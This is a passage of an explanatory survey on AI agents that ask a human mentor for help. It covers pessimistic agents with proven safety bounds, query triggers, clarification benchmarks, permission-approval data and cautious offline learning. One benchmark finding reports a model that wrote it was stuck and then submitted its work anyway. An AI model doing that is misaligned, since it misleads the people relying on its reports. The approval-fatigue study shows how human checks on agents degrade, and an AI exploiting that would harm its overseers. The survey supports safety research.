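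In one dimension, the guarantees can be practical. Suppose a mentor brakes whenever a sensor reading between 0 and 1 is above a level the agent doesn't know. For problems like this, Plaut and colleagues give a second method with explicit constants. The agent divides the range into small intervals, asks the mentor once in each interval it encounters, and reuses the answer there. After using an interval a certain number of times, it splits the interval in half and asks again in any half without an answer. Only intervals containing the braking level can cause errors, and these keep shrinking. With L = 1 and a million steps, 10,000 starting intervals give a limit of 50,000 queries and an added catastrophe risk of at most 4 percentage points, even if an adversary chooses every reading.

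Both methods assume the agent measures distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. If the agent mistakes a new danger for something familiar, it will not ask the mentor, and the proven limit on harm no longer holds.

### What each approach assumes and provides

| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues, later paper |
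|---|---|---|
| States | Finitely many | Unlimited |
| What the agent starts with | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | A limited set of policies that includes the mentor's, and a way to measure similarity |
| Mentor | Always safe, and sometimes optimal in every state | Any fixed policy that satisfies local generalization |
| Does the agent learn from rewards? | Yes | No |
| Regret relative to | The best possible policy | The mentor |
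| Growth of regret | H^(3/4) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Growth of queries | H^(1/4) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

Kosoy assumes more about the mentor than Plaut and colleagues do, and so can prove a stronger guarantee about reward. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor sometimes falls into traps, the agent may fall into them about as often without this counting as regret. The agent also cannot deliberately improve on the mentor, because it never observes rewards and learns only to predict what the mentor would do.

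The large gap in queries, 32 against 32,000 for a million steps with n = 1, leaves out the constants. With 1,000 hypotheses, N^(3/2) alone raises Kosoy's figure from 32 to about a million. The smaller exponent is therefore useful only if designers can narrow the possibilities to a short list before the agent starts. As with the bounds based on prior weight, the benefit depends on what the designers already know. Plaut and colleagues need no list of environments, but they do need a measure of similarity that captures everything relevant to safety in very few numbers, which may be just as hard to provide.

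## How often trained systems ask in practice

The agents with proven bounds are practical only on small problems, such as the restaurant task, where the imitator asked its mentor on about 1.5% of steps. A robot or a language model cannot weigh every hypothesis about its mentor, and nobody can give it a perfect measure of how much a new situation differs from familiar ones. Designers instead pick a number that takes little computation, such as a network's confidence in its next action, and have the system ask its mentor when that number crosses a threshold.

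Roboticists developed several triggers of this kind. Zhang and Cho (2017) trained a second network to predict when a simulated car would act differently from its mentor, and gave the mentor control at those moments. Menda and colleagues (2019) trained several networks on the same task and treated disagreement among them as a sign of doubt, a substitute for comparing plausible models that takes less computation. Hoque and colleagues (2021) added an estimate of how likely the robot was to fail, and tuned the thresholds to keep interventions within a set limit.

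Those robots kept learning from the mentor's corrections. In most of the later experiments, the network stays fixed, or a language model uses an answer only for the task at hand, so nothing makes the system ask less over time. These experiments can show how much each query helps, but not whether a system would eventually stop needing the mentor.

### A coin that moved

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied an agent that had learned the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels it could be anywhere, but the agent still ran to the right-hand wall, sometimes jumping over the coin on the way. The mentor was a second agent, trained on the test levels, that chose the action for one step whenever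 the first agent asked.

The simplest triggers used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. For example, one trigger made the agent ask whenever the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. Trinh and colleagues set each threshold from the training levels, such as the value that 20% of training steps fell below. Over 1,000 test levels, the agent then asked on very nearly 20% of steps, and the match was just as close for other percentages. So the network was about as confident in the test levels as it had been in training, even though its goal no longer matched the real one.

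At every query rate, even a very low one, the agent still reached the coin more often than it did alone. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. An agent that asked equally often but at random times did significantly better. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random queries helped because more of them came early in the level, when the mentor could still steer towards the coin.

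They also tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to enclose the training observations in the smallest possible sphere and scores a new observation by its distance from the center. This resembles the distance threshold in Plaut and colleagues' theory. When applied to the network's internal features, Deep SVDD did better than the triggers based on action uncertainty, but only about as well as asking at random.

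To see what a good trigger could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained one on the test levels, which designers could not normally do. It asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With those queries, the agent and mentor together did better than the mentor alone. Another trigger, trained on the same levels but given only the agent's internal features, did not respond to the coin. It asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where coins often appeared in the test levels.

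Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network probably did not represent the coin at all. During training, the agent could earn the reward just by running to the right, so its network did not need to represent the coin. If they are right, no threshold on the network's confidence could have made the agent ask at the right moment.

### Nineteen environments and no best trigger

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025), Danesh, Trinh and colleagues compared 23 methods across 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and tasks for a simulated robot arm. In each environment, the agent mastered a training version and then faced a different, often harder version alongside a mentor it had never worked with. Its score was the reward it earned minus a penalty for each query, averaged over several penalty sizes. The largest penalty equalled the mentor's average reward per step,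 so an agent that always asked would net about zero at that setting.

No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated triggers in several environments. Confidence thresholds clearly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments, the reverse of what happened with the moved coin. A trigger that works in one setting therefore may not work in another.

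Developers also have to set the threshold before the agent starts working with its mentor. Danesh and colleagues did this by simulating the arrangement on the training tasks, with a half-trained agent as the learner and the fully trained agent as the mentor. In most environments, this worked nearly as well as tuning the threshold under the real test conditions. The triggers had more room for improvement. In ten environments, a network trained on the test conditions to decide when to ask did substantially better than the best available trigger. As in CoinRun, such networks usually did better when they received the raw observations as well as the agent's internal features.

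### Language models that can ask a person

Most language-model agents have no separate trigger for asking questions. The model asks a question the same way it runs a command, by generating text, so whether it asks depends on its own judgment.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested that judgment on 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, they removed, made vague or contradicted three to five facts that the agent needed. The agent could question another language model playing a person, which supplied a missing fact only if the question asked about that fact. Given all the facts, the four models tested solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When the models had to ask for the facts, they solved 5% to 39%.

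The table shows the results for the database tasks. The number of questions is an estimate that assumes each useful question uncovered a different missing fact.

| Model | Questions per task (estimate) | Questions that were useful | Missing facts found | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0 | 55% | 14% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 54% | 23% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 54% | 61% | 61% |
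| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 36% | 59% | 65% |

Among the first three models, about half the questions were useful, and the models that asked more failed less. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about two more questions per task than Claude Opus 4.6 but found no more of the facts, because more of its questions were irrelevant. On the programming tasks, all four models failed more than 90% of the time.

Newer models are much better at this. In December 2026, the top score on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard was about 80 out of 100, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.

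*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a similar test from 100 software jobs on Upwork, a website for freelancers, each worth at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client and then wrote the software alone. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the jobs without asking anything, 49% after asking, and 75% when given the full requirements at the start. Asking therefore closed about 60% of the gap between having no answers and having the full requirements.

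The agents could ask as many questions as they liked, but by the time they stopped, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. The saved conversations contain 4,418 questions, or about five per job if the conversations come from the main runs of nine models on 100 jobs each.

Giving the agents more chances to ask did not help. When GPT-5.6 Luna could also ask the client questions while writing the software, its success rate fell from 49% to 26%. This may be because answers that arrived midway got mixed up with assumptions the agent had already built into its code. The theorems don't account for this problem because they assume that agents absorb each answer perfectly.

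### Confident mistakes and needless questions

How much doubt should make a system ask depends on what a query and a mistake each cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that a system with accurate confidence should ask whenever its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of a query / cost of a mistake).

If a mistake is four times as bad as a query, a system should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Suppose it is right 70% of the time on some kind of decision but estimates 80%. It acts, which on average is as bad as 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 queries, when it could have made one query instead. If it is right 80% of the time but estimates 70%, it makes one query, when acting would on average have been as bad as only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 queries.

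Researchers tested eight language models, none of them a frontier model, for overconfidence and underconfidence, using records of real decisions such as whether a lender approved a loan or a hotel guest cancelled a booking. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it handed the decision to a person. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's implied confidence averaged 80% and its accuracy 78%, but its confidence was up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on spotting toxic comments.

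The models also differed in how reliable a prediction had to be before they would act on it. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told each model how reliable a prediction was likely to be, Qwen3.5-9B handed over half its decisions only when reliability fell to about 55%, while Llama 4 Maverick did so at 92%. Neither model size nor model family predicted this threshold. Mixtral 8x7B was overconfident, with an implied confidence of 97%, yet it still handed over most decisions.

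Adjusting the threshold for asking can correct a system that is generally too cautious or too bold, but it can't help when the system is confident and wrong. In HiL-Bench, between 76% and 88% of the GPT models' reasoning failures on database tasks came from false beliefs. Letting these models ask changed little, because they seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed that something was missing but failed to act on it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, it wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

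Disagreement among plausible models protects Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator from confident error, but a single trained network may not contain a model that disagrees. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) moves partway back towards the Bayesian designs. In it, a small model keeps a running estimate of its probability of success and calls a stronger model when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The paper's regret bound depends on that estimate being accurate, and the paper leaves open whether the signals from current language models are good enough.

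Anomaly detectors tend to make the opposite mistake and ask too often, because they measure how unusual something is and not whether it matters. In CoinRun, the coin takes up very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters, which Trinh and colleagues suggest is one reason Deep SVDD did poorly on raw images. A detector sensitive enough to notice a moved coin might also call the mentor for every new backdrop. Trinh and colleagues did not vary the scenery alone, so the number of false alarms this would cause is unknown.

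### What people do when the system asks

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used it between late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, on about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop.)

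Anthropic's explanation is that people move from checking every action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit that account, but experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

The agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The fall does not show that an agent was learning from its mentor and needing less help, because Anthropic was improving the product throughout.

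OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs permission only to act outside it. In a sample of internal traffic from March 2026, OpenAI found that an automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox, and that 99.93% of all actions went ahead. If both figures cover the same traffic, about 8% of actions required a request (0.07% divided by 0.9%). Without the automatic reviewer, a person would have had to answer those requests.

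According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Most of the approved actions were probably harmless, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

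To test for this, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone.

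Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the classifier. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people may take more care with their own files. Still, the study supports Cohen and colleagues' doubt that a person watching an agent can reliably recognize a dangerous action.

### Approving an action is not choosing it

A permission request takes the person much less effort than a query in the theorems, because the agent has already chosen an action and the person only has to say yes or no. If an agent makes 100 such requests a day and each takes five seconds to answer, the person spends about eight minutes a day on them. If the person instead had to work out the right action each time, at two minutes each, they would spend more than three hours.

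Counts of permission requests can also overstate how often a cautious agent would need its mentor. Claude Code's original settings required approval whether or not the model was in doubt, and Codex's sandbox triggers approval requests based on where an action takes place. An agent that asked only when it was unsure might ask far less often, but its questions would be harder to answer.

Some of what people do with deployed agents is closer to answering a query. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions, which suggests they read the plans more carefully. In Anthropic's February study, the agent made 35% of its own stops to offer the user a choice between approaches and 13% to clarify a vague request. Only 11% were for approval or confirmation. Another 12% were for passwords or other access, which takes a person's time but doesn't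 require a mentor's judgment.

A high approval rate does not show that people agree with the agent, since most of the testers approved a plainly dangerous command. This matters for safety guarantees like Cohen and Hutter's because they do not cover the mentor's choices. If a person approves requests without reading them, the agent is in effect choosing the action, even though it is recorded as a human decision. The theorems also assume that the mentor's policy stays the same however often the agent asks. If a real mentor becomes less careful after 50 requests, unnecessary requests make the mentor more likely to approve a dangerous action later.

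## What holds performance near the mentor's in unfamiliar situations

Query counts measure how much of the mentor's time an agent takes up, but not how much reward it gives up by staying close to what the mentor does. No theorem limits Cohen and Hutter's agent to roughly its mentor's performance, even in unfamiliar situations, and the agent provably outperforms its mentor in at least one simple environment. But its pessimism rules out some ways of doing better, mainly those that involve something neither it nor its mentor has ever done.

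### Outperforming a mentor who flips a coin

Cohen and Hutter show that their agent does not always become indistinguishable from its mentor as the pessimism level, β, approaches 1 (Theorem 15). In their example, the agent chooses at each step between heads, for a reward of 1, and tails, for a reward of 0.5. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so it earns 0.75 per step on average. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however high β is.

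The proof starts from Corollary 6, which implies that the agent's own plan is eventually worth at least about 0.75. Suppose the agent chooses tails at some step. If it alternated between heads and tails from then on, its plan would be worth slightly less than 0.75 (0.7487 with γ = 0.99, for example), because the lower reward comes first and later rewards count for less. To reach the required value, the agent has to choose heads more often than tails over some stretch of steps beginning with that tails. The same is true whenever it chooses tails, so it chooses heads more often overall.

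The guaranteed margin is tiny. With γ = 0.99, the proof allows stretches of up to 734 steps and implies only that the agent chooses heads at least 50.07% of the time. An agent with a few simple world-models would probably do much better, because it would soon learn both rewards and could then choose heads nearly every time.

A very pessimistic agent might not always choose heads, because a run of heads longer than any before is itself an unprecedented event. Suppose the longest run so far is five, and the plausible set includes a world-model in which a sixth heads in a row ends all reward. The agent will then choose tails after every five heads in a row, at least until the mentor happens to extend a run to six. If it chose heads the rest of the time, it would still earn about 0.92 per step, well above the mentor's 0.75.

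Cohen and Hutter also imagine an observer who suspects that the coin is slightly biased towards heads. The observer would probably never become 99% certain of this if the mentor made every choice, but eventually does when the agent is choosing. Reaching that certainty is also an unprecedented event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably let the mentor choose the heads that finally convinces the observer.

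### Actions the mentor would never take

As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action that the mentor has no chance of taking goes to zero (Corollary 12). The proof treats anyone taking such an action as an event. The mentor cannot cause this event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, so it will probably never happen.

This still leaves the agent a lot of room to outperform the mentor. Suppose an operation has twenty steps, and a surgeon makes the right choice at each with probability 0.9. The surgeon gets all twenty right in only about 12% of operations. An agent that always made the surgeon's most common choice would get them all right. If the surgeon used the best technique on only one patient in fifty, the agent could learn to use it on all of them. In the coin-flip example, Corollary 12 doesn't rule anything out,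 because the mentor uses both actions.

The agent cannot introduce a technique that the surgeon would never use. Corollary 12 does not cover a technique that the surgeon would use once in a million operations, but in practice the agent would probably avoid that too, since it would be unprecedented until the surgeon had used it.

Corollary 12 also requires that at least one of the agent's world-models can identify the actions the mentor would never take. For a human mentor, this could require a nearly complete model of a person, so β may need to be even higher than it would to avoid a simple event.

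### Losing good surprises along with bad ones

The rule against unprecedented events blocks benefits as well as harms. Imagine an agent in a hospital can prescribe a familiar drug, which cures 60% of patients, or a new one that nobody has taken. Everything the agent knows about chemistry suggests that the new drug would cure 90%. Assume the true world-model also predicts this, and the agent assigns nearly all its probability to that model.

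The agent also has a copy of this model in which all reward stops forever once someone takes the new drug. If describing that event takes ten extra bits, the copy has about 1/1,024 of the true model's weight, or roughly 0.001. With β = 0.9999, the plausible set includes every model with a weight of at least 0.0001, so the copy is in it. The new drug therefore has a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent prescribes the familiar one. More laboratory work would not change this, because the copy and the true model predict the same laboratory results.

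Now suppose the new drug is a poison. "Somebody takes the new drug" still takes as many bits to describe, so the copy has the same weight as before. Any β high enough to guarantee that the agent avoids the poison also makes it avoid the cure. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) states the result for "any given novel event that a mentor would never cause", whether good or bad.

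With β = 0.99, the plausible set would contain only the true model, and the agent would prescribe the new drug. Patients would benefit if the chemistry was right, but if it was wrong, the copy would no longer protect them.

The agent may not ask about the new drug, because after years of watching a doctor prescribe the familiar one, it has little reason to expect the doctor to prescribe anything else. The doctor would probably have to try the new one without the agent's prompting.

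One success might not be enough either, because a second patient taking the new drug is also unprecedented. Larger numbers take more bits to describe, so the copies that end the reward at later patients have less weight. If the copy for the tenth patient has a tenth of the weight of the copy for the first, it falls just below the cut-off at β = 0.9999. The doctor would therefore have to prescribe the drug nine times before the agent could.

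A reader of the online post introducing Cohen and Hutter's agent remarked that it is strangely conservative, because it won't take extreme action even in an extreme situation. This is true when the agent acts on its own. In an epidemic where the familiar drug cured only 1% of patients, it would still prefer that drug to an untried one. But its mentor-models can take the epidemic into account. If some of them predict that a doctor would try something new in an emergency, the agent may well ask the doctor, who can then act.

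### Would a cautious agent still outperform a person?

An agent that only imitated its mentor would also ask less and less, and would mostly act as the mentor would. Cohen and Hutter therefore say that the value of their design depends on the agent significantly outperforming some mentors. They have no theorem showing this in complex environments, so they argue for it informally in an appendix.

Cohen and Hutter argue that an agent with no pessimism, which plans using only its most probable world-model, should be close to optimal. People are not, so the agent should outperform them at most tasks. If performance does not drop suddenly as β rises, a more pessimistic agent should still do modestly better than a person. To judge how much better an agent with β = 0.99 would do, they suggest asking how often people fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real,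 and they tentatively answer "very often".

An agent could plausibly outperform its mentor by finding patterns in what people already do. Suppose a drug works better in the morning, but doctors give it at all hours and have never noticed the difference. An agent could find the pattern in the hospital's records and start giving the drug in the morning, as doctors already sometimes do.

The safety theorem can require a β much closer to 1 than 0.99. Even for a simple event, β may have to be within a billionth of 1. For the morning drug, this stricter standard makes the agent wait only four to five times as long. Suppose the drug works for 60% of morning patients, and the only other possibility the agent considers is 50%. Starting from even odds, the agent needs about 230 morning patients on average to reach odds of 99 to 1, and about 1,030 to reach a billion to one.

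Waiting does not help if the agent can exploit the pattern only by doing something new. Chemistry might make it a billion times more likely that an untried drug works than that it doesn't, but a copy of the world in which the first dose ends all reward would fit the evidence equally well. In such cases performance does drop suddenly. In the hospital example, the new drug's pessimistic value falls from 0.9 to 0 as β passes about 0.999. With thousands of possible innovations, the drops would come at different values of β, so overall performance might decline more smoothly. But the 99% argument is much stronger evidence for the agent making better use of existing options than for it discovering new ones.

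Cohen was less confident in the online post, which called it almost certain that more pessimism makes an agent less likely to exceed human performance, though Cohen had not tried to prove this. Cohen also wrote that with β high enough to be safe, the agent "might never learn to be particularly superhuman".

In a comment below the post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, said AI systems could avoid existential catastrophe just by not taking wild, high-impact actions in new situations, a point Shah considered underrated. But Shah doubted that any method could prevent all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI if it ignored which outcomes people value. If β is high enough for people to be confident that Cohen and Hutter's agent is safe, Shah wrote, the agent might always defer to its mentor.

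A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Each new step is an unprecedented event. One possible world-model matches the truth so far but has all reward stop at the current step, whatever anyone does. As long as that model is in the plausible set, every plan has a pessimistic value of zero and the agent has to ask. If describing the stop takes ten extra bits, plus the bits needed to write down the step number, t, the model's weight is about 1/(1,024 × t), which stays above one in a billion for nearly the first million steps. If β is within a billionth of 1, the mentor would have to choose every action until then.

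Corollary 7 shows that the query probability goes to zero for any fixed β, so the agent does not defer permanently. But if 1 − β were 10⁻³³, which an event with a 100-bit description might require, the mentor would have to choose for about the first 10³⁰ steps, and Shah's worry would be justified over any realistic lifetime.

### Why a safe agent cannot aim for the optimum

Asymptotic optimality is a more ambitious goal than matching a mentor. It requires an agent to eventually do as well as possible from its current position in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues show that this goal is incompatible with safety in a dangerous enough environment, because the agent must try everything over and over.

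Suppose an agent keeps having chances to press a red button but presses it exactly twice in its life. Another environment could be identical to the real one, except that a third press would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it never presses the button a third time in either. It therefore never gets the maximum reward available in the second environment, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

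The imaginary environment is like the copy in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof, except that it gives maximum reward where the copy gives none. An asymptotically optimal agent has to act on the possibility of maximum reward, whereas a pessimistic agent has to act on the possibility of no reward.

If each press carries a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 presses is about 0.7%, and that chance approaches zero as the presses continue. The agent can avoid destruction only if it becomes too incapacitated to destroy itself, which for an advanced agent in the real world would mean losing much of its normal ability. Cohen and colleagues assume that no sequence of actions gives near-maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one might be able to stop exploring. A weaker form of asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent to be optimal only on average over time,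 leads to much the same result.

Even an ordinary Bayesian agent can sensibly give up on this goal. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing at first and has a 50% chance of starting to give 1 at some unknown time. With γ = 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103. Another try would then be worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying, even though it may be missing a higher reward.

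Cohen and colleagues knew of no guarantee for general environments that promised more than matching a mentor without dooming the agent. Kosoy's agent can approach the optimum even when its mentor is suboptimal, but only if it has a finite list of hypotheses and the mentor sometimes takes the best action. In general environments, theory therefore does not determine where a safe agent will end up in the wide gap between the mentor's level and the optimum.

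### Learning from a fixed record

Research on offline reinforcement learning shows more precisely what an agent loses by being cautious. An offline learner receives a fixed record of decisions and their results, and cannot experiment or ask for more data while it learns. The policy that produced the record corresponds to the mentor. Many offline methods are pessimistic too, because a poorly tested option can look good by luck.

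Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain the idea with a choice among several options that each pay a random reward. The learner calculates a range that probably contains each option's true average reward, then picks the option whose range has the highest lower end. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result about averages) gives a 95% range of

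observed average ± √(ln 40 / 2n),

where n is the number of trials. Suppose the record contains 900 trials of option A and only 4 of option B.

| Option | Trials | Observed average | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.6 | 0.555 to 0.645 |
| B | 4 | 0.8 | 0.12 to 1 |

A learner that compared only the averages would choose B, but a pessimistic learner chooses A. It would switch to B only if B still averaged 0.8 after about 31 trials. An offline learner never gets those 27 extra trials, so if B's true average is 0.8 and A's is 0.6, it loses 0.2 per step for as long as it operates.

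An agent with a mentor could wait for more evidence, but this could take a long time. If the mentor kept choosing B only 4 times in every 904 steps, B would overtake A after about 9,300 steps, or 41 trials of B. It would need that many because the lower end of A's range would also have risen.

The same example shows why a pessimistic learner can do nearly as well as the best option that the data cover well. If both ranges are correct, the learner's choice is worth at least 0.555, the highest lower end. A is worth at most 0.645, so the choice can be at most 0.09 worse than A, though it could be as much as 0.445 worse than B. Adding a hundred poorly tested options would not weaken the guarantee relative to A, as long as all the ranges were correct. A learner that chose the option with the highest average would not have this guarantee, because any of those options might look best by chance.

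For longer tasks, Jiang and Xie measure coverage by comparing how often a policy would take each action in each state with how often that action appears there in the data. They use the largest of these ratios, and the bound on the error grows with its square root. If the data come from a fair coin, always choosing heads has a ratio of 2, so its error bound is about 1.4 times as large as the bound for the coin-flipper's own policy. If a policy takes an action that never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee. As with Corollary 12, the guarantee allows the learner to take the mentor's actions in different proportions but doesn't cover new actions.

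A pessimistic learner needs good coverage only of the policy it hopes to match. Guarantees for ordinary methods require the data to cover every policy the learner might consider, which can be impossible. For example, if a task has twenty steps with two choices at each, and every sequence of choices leads somewhere different, at least one policy must have a ratio of about a million or more.

The learner can also combine good decisions that the mentor never made together. Suppose a mentor handles each half of a task well in one run out of 20, and success in one half is independent of success in the other. A record of 100 runs would contain about five good examples of each half but probably no run in which both went well. If what happens next depends only on the current state, the learner can join the two halves and outperform every run in the record. Cohen and Hutter do not assume that the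 environment works this way, so their agent might have to treat the combination as an unprecedented event. This is one drawback of a guarantee that covers almost any environment.

Useful coverage can be hard to find. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) notes that records from data centers under routine, rule-based control show little variety, because operators cannot let the system enter unusual conditions. A learner trained on such records would have little chance to improve on the rules. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions "even if the true value in those regions might be high".

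### When caution costs little and when it costs a lot

An agent limited to the actions it saw in training can get past that limit if it is allowed to experiment afterwards, as Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) demonstrated with two slot machines in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. *Offline Reinforcement-Learning-Based Power Control for Application-Agnostic Energy Efficiency* (2026) claims, without this exception, that no mainstream reinforcement learning algorithm can take actions it has never seen in training.

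In a test by Ni and colleagues, the policy that collected the data always played the same machine, which paid out half the time, so the data contained nothing about the other machine. They trained several models on the data and measured uncertainty by how much the models disagreed. The disagreement was about ten times larger for the unseen machine. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always played the familiar machine, as the data-collecting policy had. A Bayesian agent with no penalty briefly tried the unseen machine and then settled on the better one.

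Because it experimented briefly, the Bayesian agent earned slightly less than the cautious one when the unseen machine was worse, but clearly more when that machine was better. For example, if the unseen machine paid out 90% of the time, the cautious agent would average 50 wins in 100 plays when it could have averaged 90.

Ni and colleagues then compared a full-scale version of the Bayesian agent with leading cautious methods on 33 benchmark datasets. It performed about as well overall and set new records on seven of them. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data that had moderate coverage. This suggests that caution reduces performance only slightly when the mentor is already good, and much more when the mentor is poor. But a bad pull on a slot machine loses only one reward. If the unseen machine could have been a trap, the Bayesian agent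 might not have recovered from trying it.

A learner can also keep an existing controller as a fallback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2022 trial in which an agent trained on past data helped run the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. The agent recommended temperature settings and other targets to the existing controller, and handed control back whenever it had no safe action. The survey treats this trial as the main evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, though the trial consisted of only two field experiments.

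Developers of language models often keep the model close to a starting policy as a safeguard. They collect human judgments about which of two responses is better, train a reward model to predict those judgments, and train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model makes mistakes, the language model may learn to produce bad responses that get high scores. Developers usually prevent this by penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting policy. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give every response the same probability.

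Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tried making the reward model pessimistic instead. They repeatedly generated 64 responses to a prompt, picked the one the reward model scored highest, and adjusted the model to lower that response's score relative to a typical response from the starting policy. They also required the model to keep predicting the human judgments accurately. A response could therefore keep a high score only if the data supported it.

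A test of the method used a small language model, with about a billion parameters, to summarize text. Another language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. The starting policy, which had learned to imitate the human summaries, won 25.6% of these comparisons.

| Reward model | Penalty for moving away? | Wins against human summaries | KL divergence from starting policy |
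|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, quality collapsed under the ordinary reward model. Under the pessimistic one, the language model moved about twelve times as far from its starting policy as it did under the standard method, and still performed slightly better. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic reward model made performance worse. In a second test, in which the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, the starting policy scored 89.6 out of 100, the standard method 91.8 and the pessimistic method 98.3.

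The language model could therefore move far from the starting policy without losing quality, as long as the reward model did not overrate poorly supported responses. Xu and colleagues' theorem guarantees performance close to that of any policy in a certain class, provided the data cover that policy, which is the same condition as in the other offline results.

The summarization result is a less impressive example of outperforming a mentor. The pessimistic method did much better than an imitator of the people who wrote the original summaries. But those people are the natural mentors here, and even the best model lost to them in about 59% of comparisons.

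## Ways to reduce the asking, and what each gives up

An agent that outperforms its mentor may still take up too much of the mentor's time. Designers can reduce its queries by collecting demonstrations in advance, by making the agent less cautious or by letting another AI system answer. They can also drop the mentor and penalize the agent for departing from an imitation of trusted behavior, as many developers of language models do. Only collecting demonstrations in advance can avoid weakening a safety guarantee, but it may not save the mentor any time.

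### Collecting demonstrations in advance

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* suggests, as Cohen and Hutter do, having the mentor choose the first N actions. This raises the weight of the true mentor-model before the imitator starts, which lowers the bound on the imitator's queries.

How much this helps depends on how soon the wrong models make mistakes. Suppose the agent starts with 1,048,576 equally likely mentor-models. If half the remaining models confidently predict the wrong action at every step, each demonstration doubles the true model's weight, and after 20 demonstrations only the true model is left. Suppose instead that each wrong model errs only once, one at step 1, another at step 2, and so on. A thousand demonstrations then eliminate a thousand models, which raises the true model's weight by about 0.1%. Doubling it would take 524,288 demonstrations.

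Even when demonstrations work quickly, the theorem may guarantee little. Suppose they raise the true model's weight to 0.5 in the restaurant task. With α = 0.005, the true model has at most a 1% chance of ever leaving the plausible set. The bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities falls from about 2 × 10⁵⁰ to about 8 billion, but that still allows the imitator to ask at every step for about the first 8 billion steps.

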